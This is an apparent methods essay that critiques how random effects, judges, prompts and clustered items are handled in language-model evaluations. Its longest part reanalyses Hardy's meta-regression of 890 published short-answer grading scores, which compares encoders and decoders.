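| Leftover error | 15.0% |

The benchmark component reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which cancel out when all the models are tested on the same six. Of the remaining variance, contributors account for 15%, architecture for 7% and deployment type for 3%. The contributor share includes differences in training data, computing power and documentation that the leaderboard doesn't record, so Hardy and colleagues stress that it isn't the causal effect of a person.

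They then added model size, with a slope that could vary across every factor and combination. They summarise the result with a reliability instead of an interval for the average slope:

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + sum of slope variances) = 0.53

The slopes therefore have a standard deviation almost as large as their average. If they are normally distributed, about one setting in seven has a negative slope, meaning that larger models do worse there. Benchmarks account for 30% of the slope variance, contributors for 17% and architectures for 13%. The average benefit of size could still be estimated precisely despite this variation.

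A second analysis estimated a general ability that underlies all six benchmarks. Its slope for size had a reliability of 0.97, but Hardy and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable. When they ranked models by this ability, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of them remained in the top 10%.

The variance decomposition covers 4,000 models but has no random effect for the individual model. A model's ability affects all six of its scores, yet the specification represents that ability only through contributor, architecture and deployment type. If one contributor submits ten chat-tuned models with the same architecture, the differences among them go into the residual error. Architecture is also an imperfect substitute for the base checkpoint, since different checkpoints can have the same architecture. It would be better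 to record each submission's base checkpoint and nest submissions within checkpoints.

### Judges and prompts

Evaluations that use language models as judges have additional factors with very few members, such as judges and prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* includes an experiment with AILuminate, a test of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judge models rated 141 responses, using five versions of the judging prompt. In the formula for crossed factors, adding items doesn't reduce the terms for judges, prompts or their interaction. Judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating and the prompt-by-judge interaction for 12.4%, so even unlimited items would reduce the standard error by only about a quarter.

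Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only a further 5%. In this experiment and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

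An interval that ignores these terms becomes less trustworthy as the dataset grows. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, naive intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000. The intervals were meant to cover the average over three judges and five prompts, but with more comparisons they narrowed around the result for a single judge and prompt.

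The shares look quite different on MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and four versions of the prompt accounted for 2.7%. A fifth version didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the model gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would raise the prompt share to 70%. A variance component depends on which prompts or items are in the data, so one badly written prompt can dominate it.

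The judge component in the safety experiment has the same weakness, since it is estimated from only three judges. The specification treats the judges as fixed, but the proposed interval adds a variance for generalising to new judges and uses a critical value of 1.96. That interval is too wide for inference about the same three judges, with coverage of 99% to 100% in simulations. It is probably too narrow for new judges, because the critical value with three judges should be up to 4.3.

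The specification also has no term for the request, although the 141 responses came from four models answering 36 requests, so each request appears up to four times. It has no interaction between the tested model and the judge either. Anand found that this interaction can limit comparisons between systems no matter how many items there are.

### Small correlations in large clusters

A factor with few members can matter even if its variance component is tiny. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one, for example after ten rejections in a row. The experiment covered 12 models and 63 items, and each of its 8,387 rows records the shift for one model, one item and one kind of conversation. The average shift was about five percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.21, from a bootstrap over items).

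The intraclass correlation was 0.066 for items and 0.026 for models. Temkit used the larger one to calculate a design effect, which gave about 870 effective rows. But each model has around 700 rows and each item only 133, so the models contribute more to the uncertainty. With the total variance set to 1, the crossed formula gives

0.066/63 + 0.026/12 + 0.908/8,387 = 0.0033

or about 300 effective rows, assuming a balanced table. For a claim about new models as well as new items, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.29. Temkit's conclusion that the effect exists survives, but its size is far less certain than the bootstrap suggests.

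Temkit's main regression has a random effect for models but none for items, even though items had the larger variance component. This can matter within a single subject area, which has only 21 items. In content moderation, the naive test gave p < 10⁻⁷, but the interval that allowed for shared items included zero. Treating the 12 models as independent is also optimistic. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B, the only two with an average shift in the opposite direction, belong to the same family.

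### Published papers as clusters

Researchers who pool published results usually make the paper the main grouping factor. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) pools 195 accuracies from 20 studies that classified the sentiment of tweets. The studies predate the wide use of large language models, and each contributed between 2 and 39 accuracies. It uses the usual three-level model, with accuracies nested in studies.

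The pooled accuracy was 80% (95% interval 75% to 85%), but this interval describes only the average over studies. Rohde and colleagues attribute 71% of the variance to differences between studies, 29% to differences within them, and almost none to sampling error. These variance components imply that a single result from a new study could be anywhere from about 47% to 99%.

Rohde and colleagues also fitted meta-regressions and compared them using a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. The best regression used the machine-learning method, the language and the number of sentiment classes as predictors. To stabilise the variances, they analysed a transformed accuracy that runs from 0 to about 1.57.

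| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network rather than classical method | 0.134 | 0.096 to 0.173 |
| Language other than English | −0.183 | −0.347 to −0.019 |
| 3 or 10 classes rather than 2 | −0.156 | −0.292 to −0.020 |

For English tweets sorted into two classes, the first coefficient raises the predicted accuracy from about 87% to 94%. Its interval is much narrower than the other two because many studies tested several methods on the same tweets, whereas language and the number of classes mostly vary between studies. However, a random slope for the method would probably widen the interval.

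Rohde and colleagues also fitted a model with all 12 recorded features, which required 29 coefficients. The coefficient for studies that did not specify the topic of their tweets was −0.32, with an interval from −16.4 to 15.8. That width matches a t distribution with one degree of freedom, and it shows that twenty studies can't support so many study-level predictors. If the software had based the degrees of freedom on the 195 rows, the interval would have extended only about 2.5 either side of the estimate.

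The nested structure would be wrong if several studies used the same tweets. Rohde and colleagues recorded whether each dataset already existed or was collected by the researchers, but not which dataset it was, so we can't tell from the article whether studies shared data. Overlap is plausible, since 12 of the 20 titles mention COVID-19 and some studies used existing data. As a bad case, if the 20 studies used only ten datasets, two studies to each, and all the variance between studies came from the datasets, the interval for the pooled accuracy would widen to about 72% to 88%.

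Methods recur across studies, and Rohde and colleagues handled this with fixed effects for four broad groups of methods. Logistic regression and naive Bayes, for example, are both in the classical group. A crossed random effect for the specific algorithm would allow for differences within these groups. Adding a random effect for the dataset would require going back to the 20 papers to identify their data. This isn't necessary for Hardy's 890 short-answer scores, where the shared items are known.

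## A meta-regression of 890 published scores, step by step

Hardy's *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, published in March 2026, pools 890 published scores for language models that graded pupils' answers to the same ten questions. Hardy wanted to know which features of a model or an item go with better grading. The most striking finding is that decoders seem to grade much worse than encoders. A decoder, such as GPT-4, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a researcher can ask it for a grade. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, processes the whole text at once, and a researcher adds a small output layer that produces a grade. Hardy fitted six specifications and a Bayesian version of the last one, so readers can see how far each finding depends on the random effects.

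### Measuring agreement with a human grader

The ten items are exam questions in science and reading from ASAP-SAS, a public dataset of American pupils' answers. Human graders gave each answer 0 to 2 or 0 to 3 points. Each score in the meta-regression is a quadratic weighted kappa (κ), which measures how well a model's grades agree with the human ones. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) gives the formula. A disagreement between a human grade i and a model's grade j has the weight

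wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

where N is the number of possible grades, and

κ = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼ × Oᵢⱼ) / (sum of wᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that received that pair of grades. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect to receive it if the human and the model used each grade as often as they do now, but independently of each other.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a human and a model each grade 100 answers, and both give 40 zeros, 40 ones and 20 twos. Chance alone would produce 48 disagreements of one point and 16 of two points. One-point disagreements count a quarter as much as two-point ones, so the weighted total is 48/4 + 16 = 28. If the two graders disagree on 32 answers, always by one point, the observed total is 8 and κ is 1 − 8/28 = 0.71. If four of the 32 disagreements are by two points, the observed total is 11 and κ falls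 to 0.61, although the model has made no more errors.

Hardy then applied the Fisher transformation,

z = ½ × ln((1 + κ) / (1 − κ))

which stretches the scale near 1, where scores have little room to rise. It turns 0.45 into 0.48, 0.75 into 0.97 and 0.95 into 1.83. A rise in κ from 0.75 to 0.95 is therefore about three times as large on this scale as a rise from 0.45 to 0.65. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts z back into κ.

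### Eight studies of unequal size

Hardy's search found 75 papers that had tested a pretrained language model on this dataset in some form. Eight qualified, and most of the others used a different measure or left out some of the items. Three of the eight are *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (Ormerod and Kwako, 2024) and *Evaluating the Potential of LLMs for Better Short Answer Scoring* (Todorov, Klunder and Belloni, 2025). The other five are by Sivakumar and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, Surya and colleagues, Jiang and Bosch, and Ormerod alone.

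| Study | Encoder rows | Decoder rows | Training regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 0 | 360 | prompting |
| Ormerod | 130 | 0 | full fine-tuning |
| Zeng and colleagues | 120 | 0 | full fine-tuning |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 70 | all four |
| Ormerod and Kwako | 0 | 80 | light fine-tuning, prompting |
| Jiang and Bosch | 0 | 60 | prompting, multi-prompt |
| Todorov and colleagues | 40 | 0 | full fine-tuning |
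| Surya and colleagues | 10 | 0 | full fine-tuning |

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters on graded examples, while light fine-tuning trains only small added matrices. Hardy's "multi-prompt" regime seems to cover systems that combine several prompts. One of these, by Kim and colleagues, uses a language model to check each answer for particular statements and an ordinary regression to convert the results into a grade.

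Sivakumar and colleagues contributed 40% of the rows, so the effective number of studies is only about 4.4. The data cover about 20 models, and 200 of the rows are BERT scores.

The largest study's scores for item 3 look wrong. They match what random grades would produce, and Hardy could not reproduce them. Hardy reports excluding them, but the 890 rows still seem to include them. Each of the study's six models has 60 rows, which fits six rows for each of ten items but can't be divided evenly among nine. Item 3 is a reading item and all six models are decoders, so including these rows would make the reading and decoder penalties look larger.

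### Architecture or training regime?

All 320 encoder rows come from full fine-tuning, and none of the 570 decoder rows do. The encoder count includes ten rows from XLNet, a hybrid. Any comparison of the two architectures in these data is therefore also a comparison of full fine-tuning with all other training regimes. Only Kim and colleagues clearly tested both architectures in one study.

A few excluded rows would have broken the pattern. Todorov and colleagues also tried BERT both with light fine-tuning and with no training on the task, but Hardy removed those results because they were close to chance and the methods seemed misapplied. That may well be right, but Hardy kept the poor results of prompted decoders, including a κ of 0.04 for one model on item 3 in Ormerod and Kwako's study.

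Studies that changed the training regime suggest it matters far more than architecture. Ormerod and Kwako tested four small open decoders on all ten items. With prompting alone, the models averaged a κ of between 0.23 and 0.43. After light fine-tuning, they averaged 0.75 to 0.76, about the same as BERT at 0.75, and each model did better on every item than it had with prompting. The average gain was about 0.6 on the Fisher scale, larger than any decoder penalty in Hardy's regressions. However, the rule for the prompted models was harsh, since an answer got zero points if the model's first token wasn't a whole number.

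Kim and colleagues used the dataset's original test answers for every system:

| System | Regime | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | full fine-tuning | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa (encoder) | full fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (decoder), three versions | light fine-tuning | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 (decoder) | prompting with graded examples | 0.63 |

The instruction-tuned Llama without a rubric scored an average of 0.004 higher than BERT when compared item by item, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.03. This comparison doesn't isolate architecture either, because Llama is about 70 times larger and was fine-tuned differently. But a decoder that had learned from graded examples did as well as the encoders, and the decoder that was only prompted did worse.

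### Six specifications and a Bayesian refit

The same nine coefficients appear in every specification. Three are baselines for different types of tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The others are for the tokenizer's vocabulary size, the square of that size, the agreement between human graders on the item, whether it is a reading item, whether the model is a decoder, and the logarithm of the model's size. Only the random effects change. In lme4's notation they are roughly:

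```
1:  (1 | item) + (1 | study:model:regime)
2:  (1 | item) + (1 | study) + (1 | model)
3:  specification 2 + (1 | regime)
4:  specification 3 + a shift for every pair of factors
5:  specification 4 + shifts for three sets of triples
6:  (0 + item | study) + (0 + item | model) + (0 + item | regime)
```

Specification 6 gives every study, model and regime its own set of ten item deviations. It has no item shift that applies across the whole table.

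The next table shows four of the coefficients with 95% intervals. Hardy converts each one with tanh before reporting it, which makes little difference to small values.

| Specification | Model size | Vocabulary size | Decoder | Reading item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) | 0.35 (0.13 to 0.54) | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.14) | −0.22 (−0.37 to −0.05) |
| 2 | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.18) | −0.25 (−0.42 to −0.07) | −0.22 (−0.37 to −0.05) |
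| 3 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.35) | −0.46 (−0.78 to 0.05) | −0.22 (−0.37 to −0.05) |
| 4 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.23) | −0.40 (−0.70 to 0.03) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.06) |
| 5 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.04 (−0.15 to 0.22) | −0.40 (−0.70 to 0.03) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.07) |
| 6 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.04) | −0.23 (−0.26 to −0.21) |
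| 6, Bayesian | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.10 (−0.04 to 0.24) | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.14) | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03) |

### Model size and vocabulary size

Larger models do worse in specification 1 and better from specification 3 onwards, probably because the largest models, such as GPT-4, appear in the data only with prompting. Without a shift for regimes, the size coefficient includes part of prompting's negative effect on scores. Adding the shift makes the coefficient mostly a comparison of larger and smaller models under the same regime.

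The vocabulary coefficient is large in specification 1, but its interval includes zero in all the others. Specification 1 has no shift for models, so a model's results in different studies can count as independent evidence about its tokenizer. Hardy's claim about vocabulary depends on the squared term, which is negative in the Bayesian refit (−0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to just below zero). A negative squared term means that agreement peaks at an intermediate vocabulary size. Hardy suggests that small vocabularies break children's misspellings into too many fragments, while very large ones contain tokens that rarely appeared in training. In specification 4, however, the squared term is −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04.

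### The decoder penalty

Adding a shift for regimes makes the decoder interval almost three times as wide on the Fisher scale, and the interval includes zero in specifications 3 to 6. It widens because all the encoder scores come from full fine-tuning and all the decoder scores come from the other three regimes. If regimes had fixed effects, the decoder coefficient could not be estimated, because it would compare the same rows as the coefficient for full fine-tuning. Random effects make an estimate possible only by assuming that the shift for full fine-tuning comes from the same distribution as the other three shifts. The sample size for the decoder coefficient is effectively four regimes.

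In the Bayesian refit, the interval excludes zero again. Hardy relies on this estimate, but its apparent precision may come from the prior. A regime's overall shift in specification 6 is the average of its ten item deviations. Hardy's prior treats all correlation matrices for the ten items as equally plausible, which puts 95% of the probability for any single correlation between about −0.58 and 0.58. Weakly correlated deviations largely cancel in an average. If they are uncorrelated and equally variable, the variance of the overall shift is a tenth of the variance of one deviation.

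Real regimes don't seem to behave like that, since light fine-tuning helped on every item in Ormerod and Kwako's study. A prior that expects the deviations to cancel leaves less room to attribute the gap to regimes, so the decoder coefficient looks more certain. This is an inference from the formulas, and Hardy doesn't report a refit with a different prior that could confirm it.

### Ten items counted many times over

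The estimated reading penalty hardly moves, but its interval becomes about six times narrower in specification 6. Five of the ten items test reading and five test science. A simpler specification, which Hardy fitted to 490 of the rows, puts the standard deviation between items at 0.10 on the Fisher scale after accounting for the predictors. The difference between two averages of five items then has a standard error of at least

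√(0.10²/5 + 0.10²/5) = 0.063

With seven degrees of freedom (ten items minus three item-level coefficients), the critical value is 2.36. For an estimate of −0.21, this gives an interval from −0.36 to −0.06, almost identical to the interval from specification 4.

The interval from −0.26 to −0.21 in specification 6 is too narrow for a claim about reading items in general. The paper doesn't explain why, but the cause is probably the missing item shift. Without it, the specification treats an item's difficulty as a new random draw in every study, model and regime. If item 7 is hard for 20 models, that counts as 20 separate pieces of evidence that reading is hard, although all of them may reflect one awkward question. Dividing 0.063 by √20 gives 0.014, and the reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.013. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that this mechanism is large enough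 to explain the narrowing. The coefficient for agreement between human graders, which is also a feature of items, has the same problem. Its interval shrinks from ±0.22 in specification 4 to about ±0.06.

The Bayesian refit also omits the shared item shift, yet it widens the reading interval to −0.37 to −0.03, which is about as wide as it should be. The prior on correlations could also explain this widening. Weakly correlated item deviations cancel in a regime's overall shift, but not in the difference between its reading items and its science items, and four regimes are too few to rule out large differences of this kind.

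### Was specification 6 a good choice?

Hardy chose specification 6 because models often do well on one item and badly on another, and this instability matters to anyone who wants to use them in schools. The paper also argues that simpler specifications mistake such patterns for noise. That is a reasonable objection to specifications 1 to 3. But specification 4 already has a shift for every combination of item and study, item and model, and item and regime. Specification 6 adds a separate variance for each item and a separate correlation for each pair of items, at a high cost in parameters:

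| Specification | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −360 | −302 |
| 2 | 13 | −418 | −356 |
| 3 | 14 | −712 | −645 |
| 4 | 20 | −975 | −879 |
| 5 | 23 | −969 | −859 |
| 6 | 175 | −846 | −7 |

Lower values are better, so both criteria favour specification 4. Hardy also reports a likelihood-ratio test of specification 6 against specification 5, with a p-value of 0.06. The test isn't strictly valid, because specification 5 isn't a special case of specification 6. It contains an item shift that specification 6 lacks.

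Specification 6 has one 10 × 10 covariance matrix each for models, studies and regimes. Each matrix has 55 parameters, so with nine coefficients and the residual variance the total is 175. The data can't determine the matrices for regimes or studies, because four regimes can show at most four independent patterns across ten items, and eight studies at most eight. This is an extreme case of the maximal structure that psycholinguists have argued about. Hardy recognised the problem and refitted the specification with priors to avoid overconfidence from estimates at the boundary. However, the estimates then depend on the priors wherever the data are uninformative. For example, the prior for each standard deviation puts half its probability above 1.9, on a scale where the distance from chance agreement to a κ of 0.95 is 1.83.

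### The check with 490 rows

As a robustness check, Hardy removed the studies by Sivakumar and Todorov and their colleagues and fitted nine further specifications to the remaining 490 rows. The effective number of studies rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.9, despite the loss of 400 rows, because no single study dominated the remaining data.

The reading penalty stays between −0.20 and −0.24 across the nine specifications, and all nine intervals exclude zero. The decoder penalty ranges from −0.14 to −0.28, and eight of its nine intervals include zero. The squared vocabulary term is negative in all nine specifications and its intervals all exclude zero, so the evidence for it is stronger here than in most of the main analysis. Model size, which seemed to help in the main analysis, has a coefficient of zero or −0.01 here.

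In the four most complex specifications, several correlations between random effects are reported as exactly 0.76 or −0.76. The hyperbolic tangent of 1 is 0.76, so Hardy's conversion from the Fisher scale probably transformed the correlations too. If so, the original estimates were exactly 1 and −1, which means the fits were singular. These specifications let the decoder penalty vary between regimes, even though no regime contains both architectures, so the data can't show how it varies. The only decoder interval that excludes zero comes from one of these fits.

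The simplest specification has separate shifts for models, studies, regimes and items. Its standard deviations are 0.07 for models, 0.08 for studies, 0.21 for regimes, 0.10 for items and 0.13 for the leftover error. With 15 models, six studies, four regimes and ten items, the crossed formula gives the variance of the overall average as

0.07²/15 + 0.08²/6 + 0.21²/4 + 0.10²/10 + 0.13²/490 = 0.0135

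The standard error is therefore 0.116. If the rows were independent, it would be 0.013, about a ninth as large. The 490 scores carry about as much information about the average as six independent scores would. The formula assumes a balanced table, and allowing for the unequal numbers of rows raises the standard error to about 0.14.

Regimes account for 82% of the variance in that formula. For a claim about only these four regimes, the standard error would fall to 0.05. For the decoder coefficient, the regimes alone contribute a standard error of

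√(0.21² × (1 + 1/3)) = 0.24

because one regime is on one side of the comparison and three are on the other. The interval Hardy reports for this specification implies 0.25, so uncertainty about regimes explains nearly all of it. The interval also appears to use the normal critical value of about 2. With four regimes, there are only two degrees of freedom and the critical value should be 4.3. The interval would then be about ±1 on the Fisher scale, too wide to say anything useful about decoders.

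### What a gap of 0.37 means

Hardy writes in the abstract that decoders underperform encoders by 0.37, "a substantial difference in agreement with humans". The Bayesian coefficient is −0.39 on the Fisher scale, and 0.37 is tanh(0.39), not a difference in κ. Applying tanh to a coefficient gives a difference in κ only if the starting κ is zero, which means agreement no better than chance.

To find the drop from a realistic starting point, an analyst has to convert the baseline to the Fisher scale, add the coefficient and convert the result back. The Bayesian refit gives a baseline κ of 0.78 for the most common type of tokenizer:

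1. the Fisher transformation of 0.78 is 1.05;
2. subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66; and
3. tanh(0.66) is about 0.58.

The drop is therefore about 0.2. Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives drops of 0.06 and 0.41. The reading coefficient of −0.21 converts to a drop of about 0.1. A tenfold increase in model size raises κ by about 0.02.

The decoder coefficient also compares models of equal size, but the data contain hardly any such pairs. BERT has about 0.1 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 has 8 billion, and Hardy's table of studies lists GPT-4 at nearly 1,800 billion. If the regression measures size as that table does, GPT-4's size offsets most of the decoder penalty, and the predicted κ is 0.76 for BERT and 0.69 for GPT-4 when the other predictors are equal.

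### Unweighted rows and shared answers

Hardy gives every row the same weight and does not include a known sampling variance. This probably does little harm. For an ordinary correlation, the sampling variance on the Fisher scale is about 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of answers. Kim and colleagues had between 295 and 599 test answers per item, which gives an average variance of about 0.002. This approximation should be close enough for weighted kappa, which isn't exactly a correlation. The leftover variance in the simplest specification for the 490 rows is 0.13², or 0.017, so sampling error accounts for only about an eighth of it.

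The sampling errors are also correlated, because different systems graded the same answers. Kim and colleagues and Todorov and colleagues both used the original test set of about 5,200 answers. Ormerod and Kwako reused a different split of the data from earlier work, including Ormerod's, so those two studies also share test answers. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would add only about 0.001 to the estimated item variance of 0.01. This is a small problem compared with the overlap between architecture and regime.

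### Which findings survive

Hardy warns readers to interpret only the direction of the coefficients, not their size. This warning is hard to reconcile with the 0.37 in the abstract. Hardy also notes that vocabulary size and tokenizer type are partly confounded with model families, that one number can't capture all the ways graders disagree, and that a normal distribution may fit κ poorly near its limits.

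The reading penalty is the most secure finding, because it has the same sign and a similar size in every specification and in the smaller dataset. But it rests on five varied reading questions from one dataset. In Kim and colleagues' results, BERT averaged 0.79 on the five science items, 0.74 on the three reading items about informational texts and 0.69 on the two about literature. Item 7 asks pupils for a character trait of a girl called Rose, supported by a detail from the story. Models often accepted "frustrated" or "caring for her sister" as a trait, although the first is an emotion and the second an action. Human graders agreed almost perfectly on this item, with a κ of 0.97, while GPT-4's κ was only 0.50.

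Hardy concludes more generally that the items on which humans disagree are not the ones that are difficult for models. Item 7 shows that an item's difficulty for humans can differ from its difficulty for models, but the regression is weaker evidence for the general conclusion than it seems. In the Bayesian refit, the coefficient for human agreement is 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Human agreement ranges from 0.69 to 0.97 across the ten items, or about 1.3 units on the Fisher scale. At the upper end of the interval, the items with the least and most human agreement would differ by almost 0.4, which is more than the reading penalty. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship or with a strong one in either direction.

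The evidence that larger models grade better is weak, because the effect disappears in the smaller dataset. This may be because size matters mainly for prompting. Ormerod and Kwako quote an earlier result in which GPT-4 averaged 0.68, far above the small decoders they prompted themselves. With fine-tuning, BERT and Llama performed about equally well. A single coefficient for size can't represent both patterns. The vocabulary effect is also uncertain, since it is clear in the smaller dataset but not in the specification that best fits the full dataset.

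The data show that prompted decoders up to GPT-4.1, all of them old by late 2026, graded these ten items less accurately than models fine-tuned on graded answers. They don't establish that the decoder penalty is due to architecture. Hardy's estimates also support this narrower reading, because the item deviations for studies and regimes were often larger than those for models. Hardy acknowledges that choices about data, prompting and fine-tuning can outweigh architecture. Separating the effects of architecture from those of training would require new scores on the same ten items, from fully fine-tuned decoders and from encoders with successful light fine-tuning.
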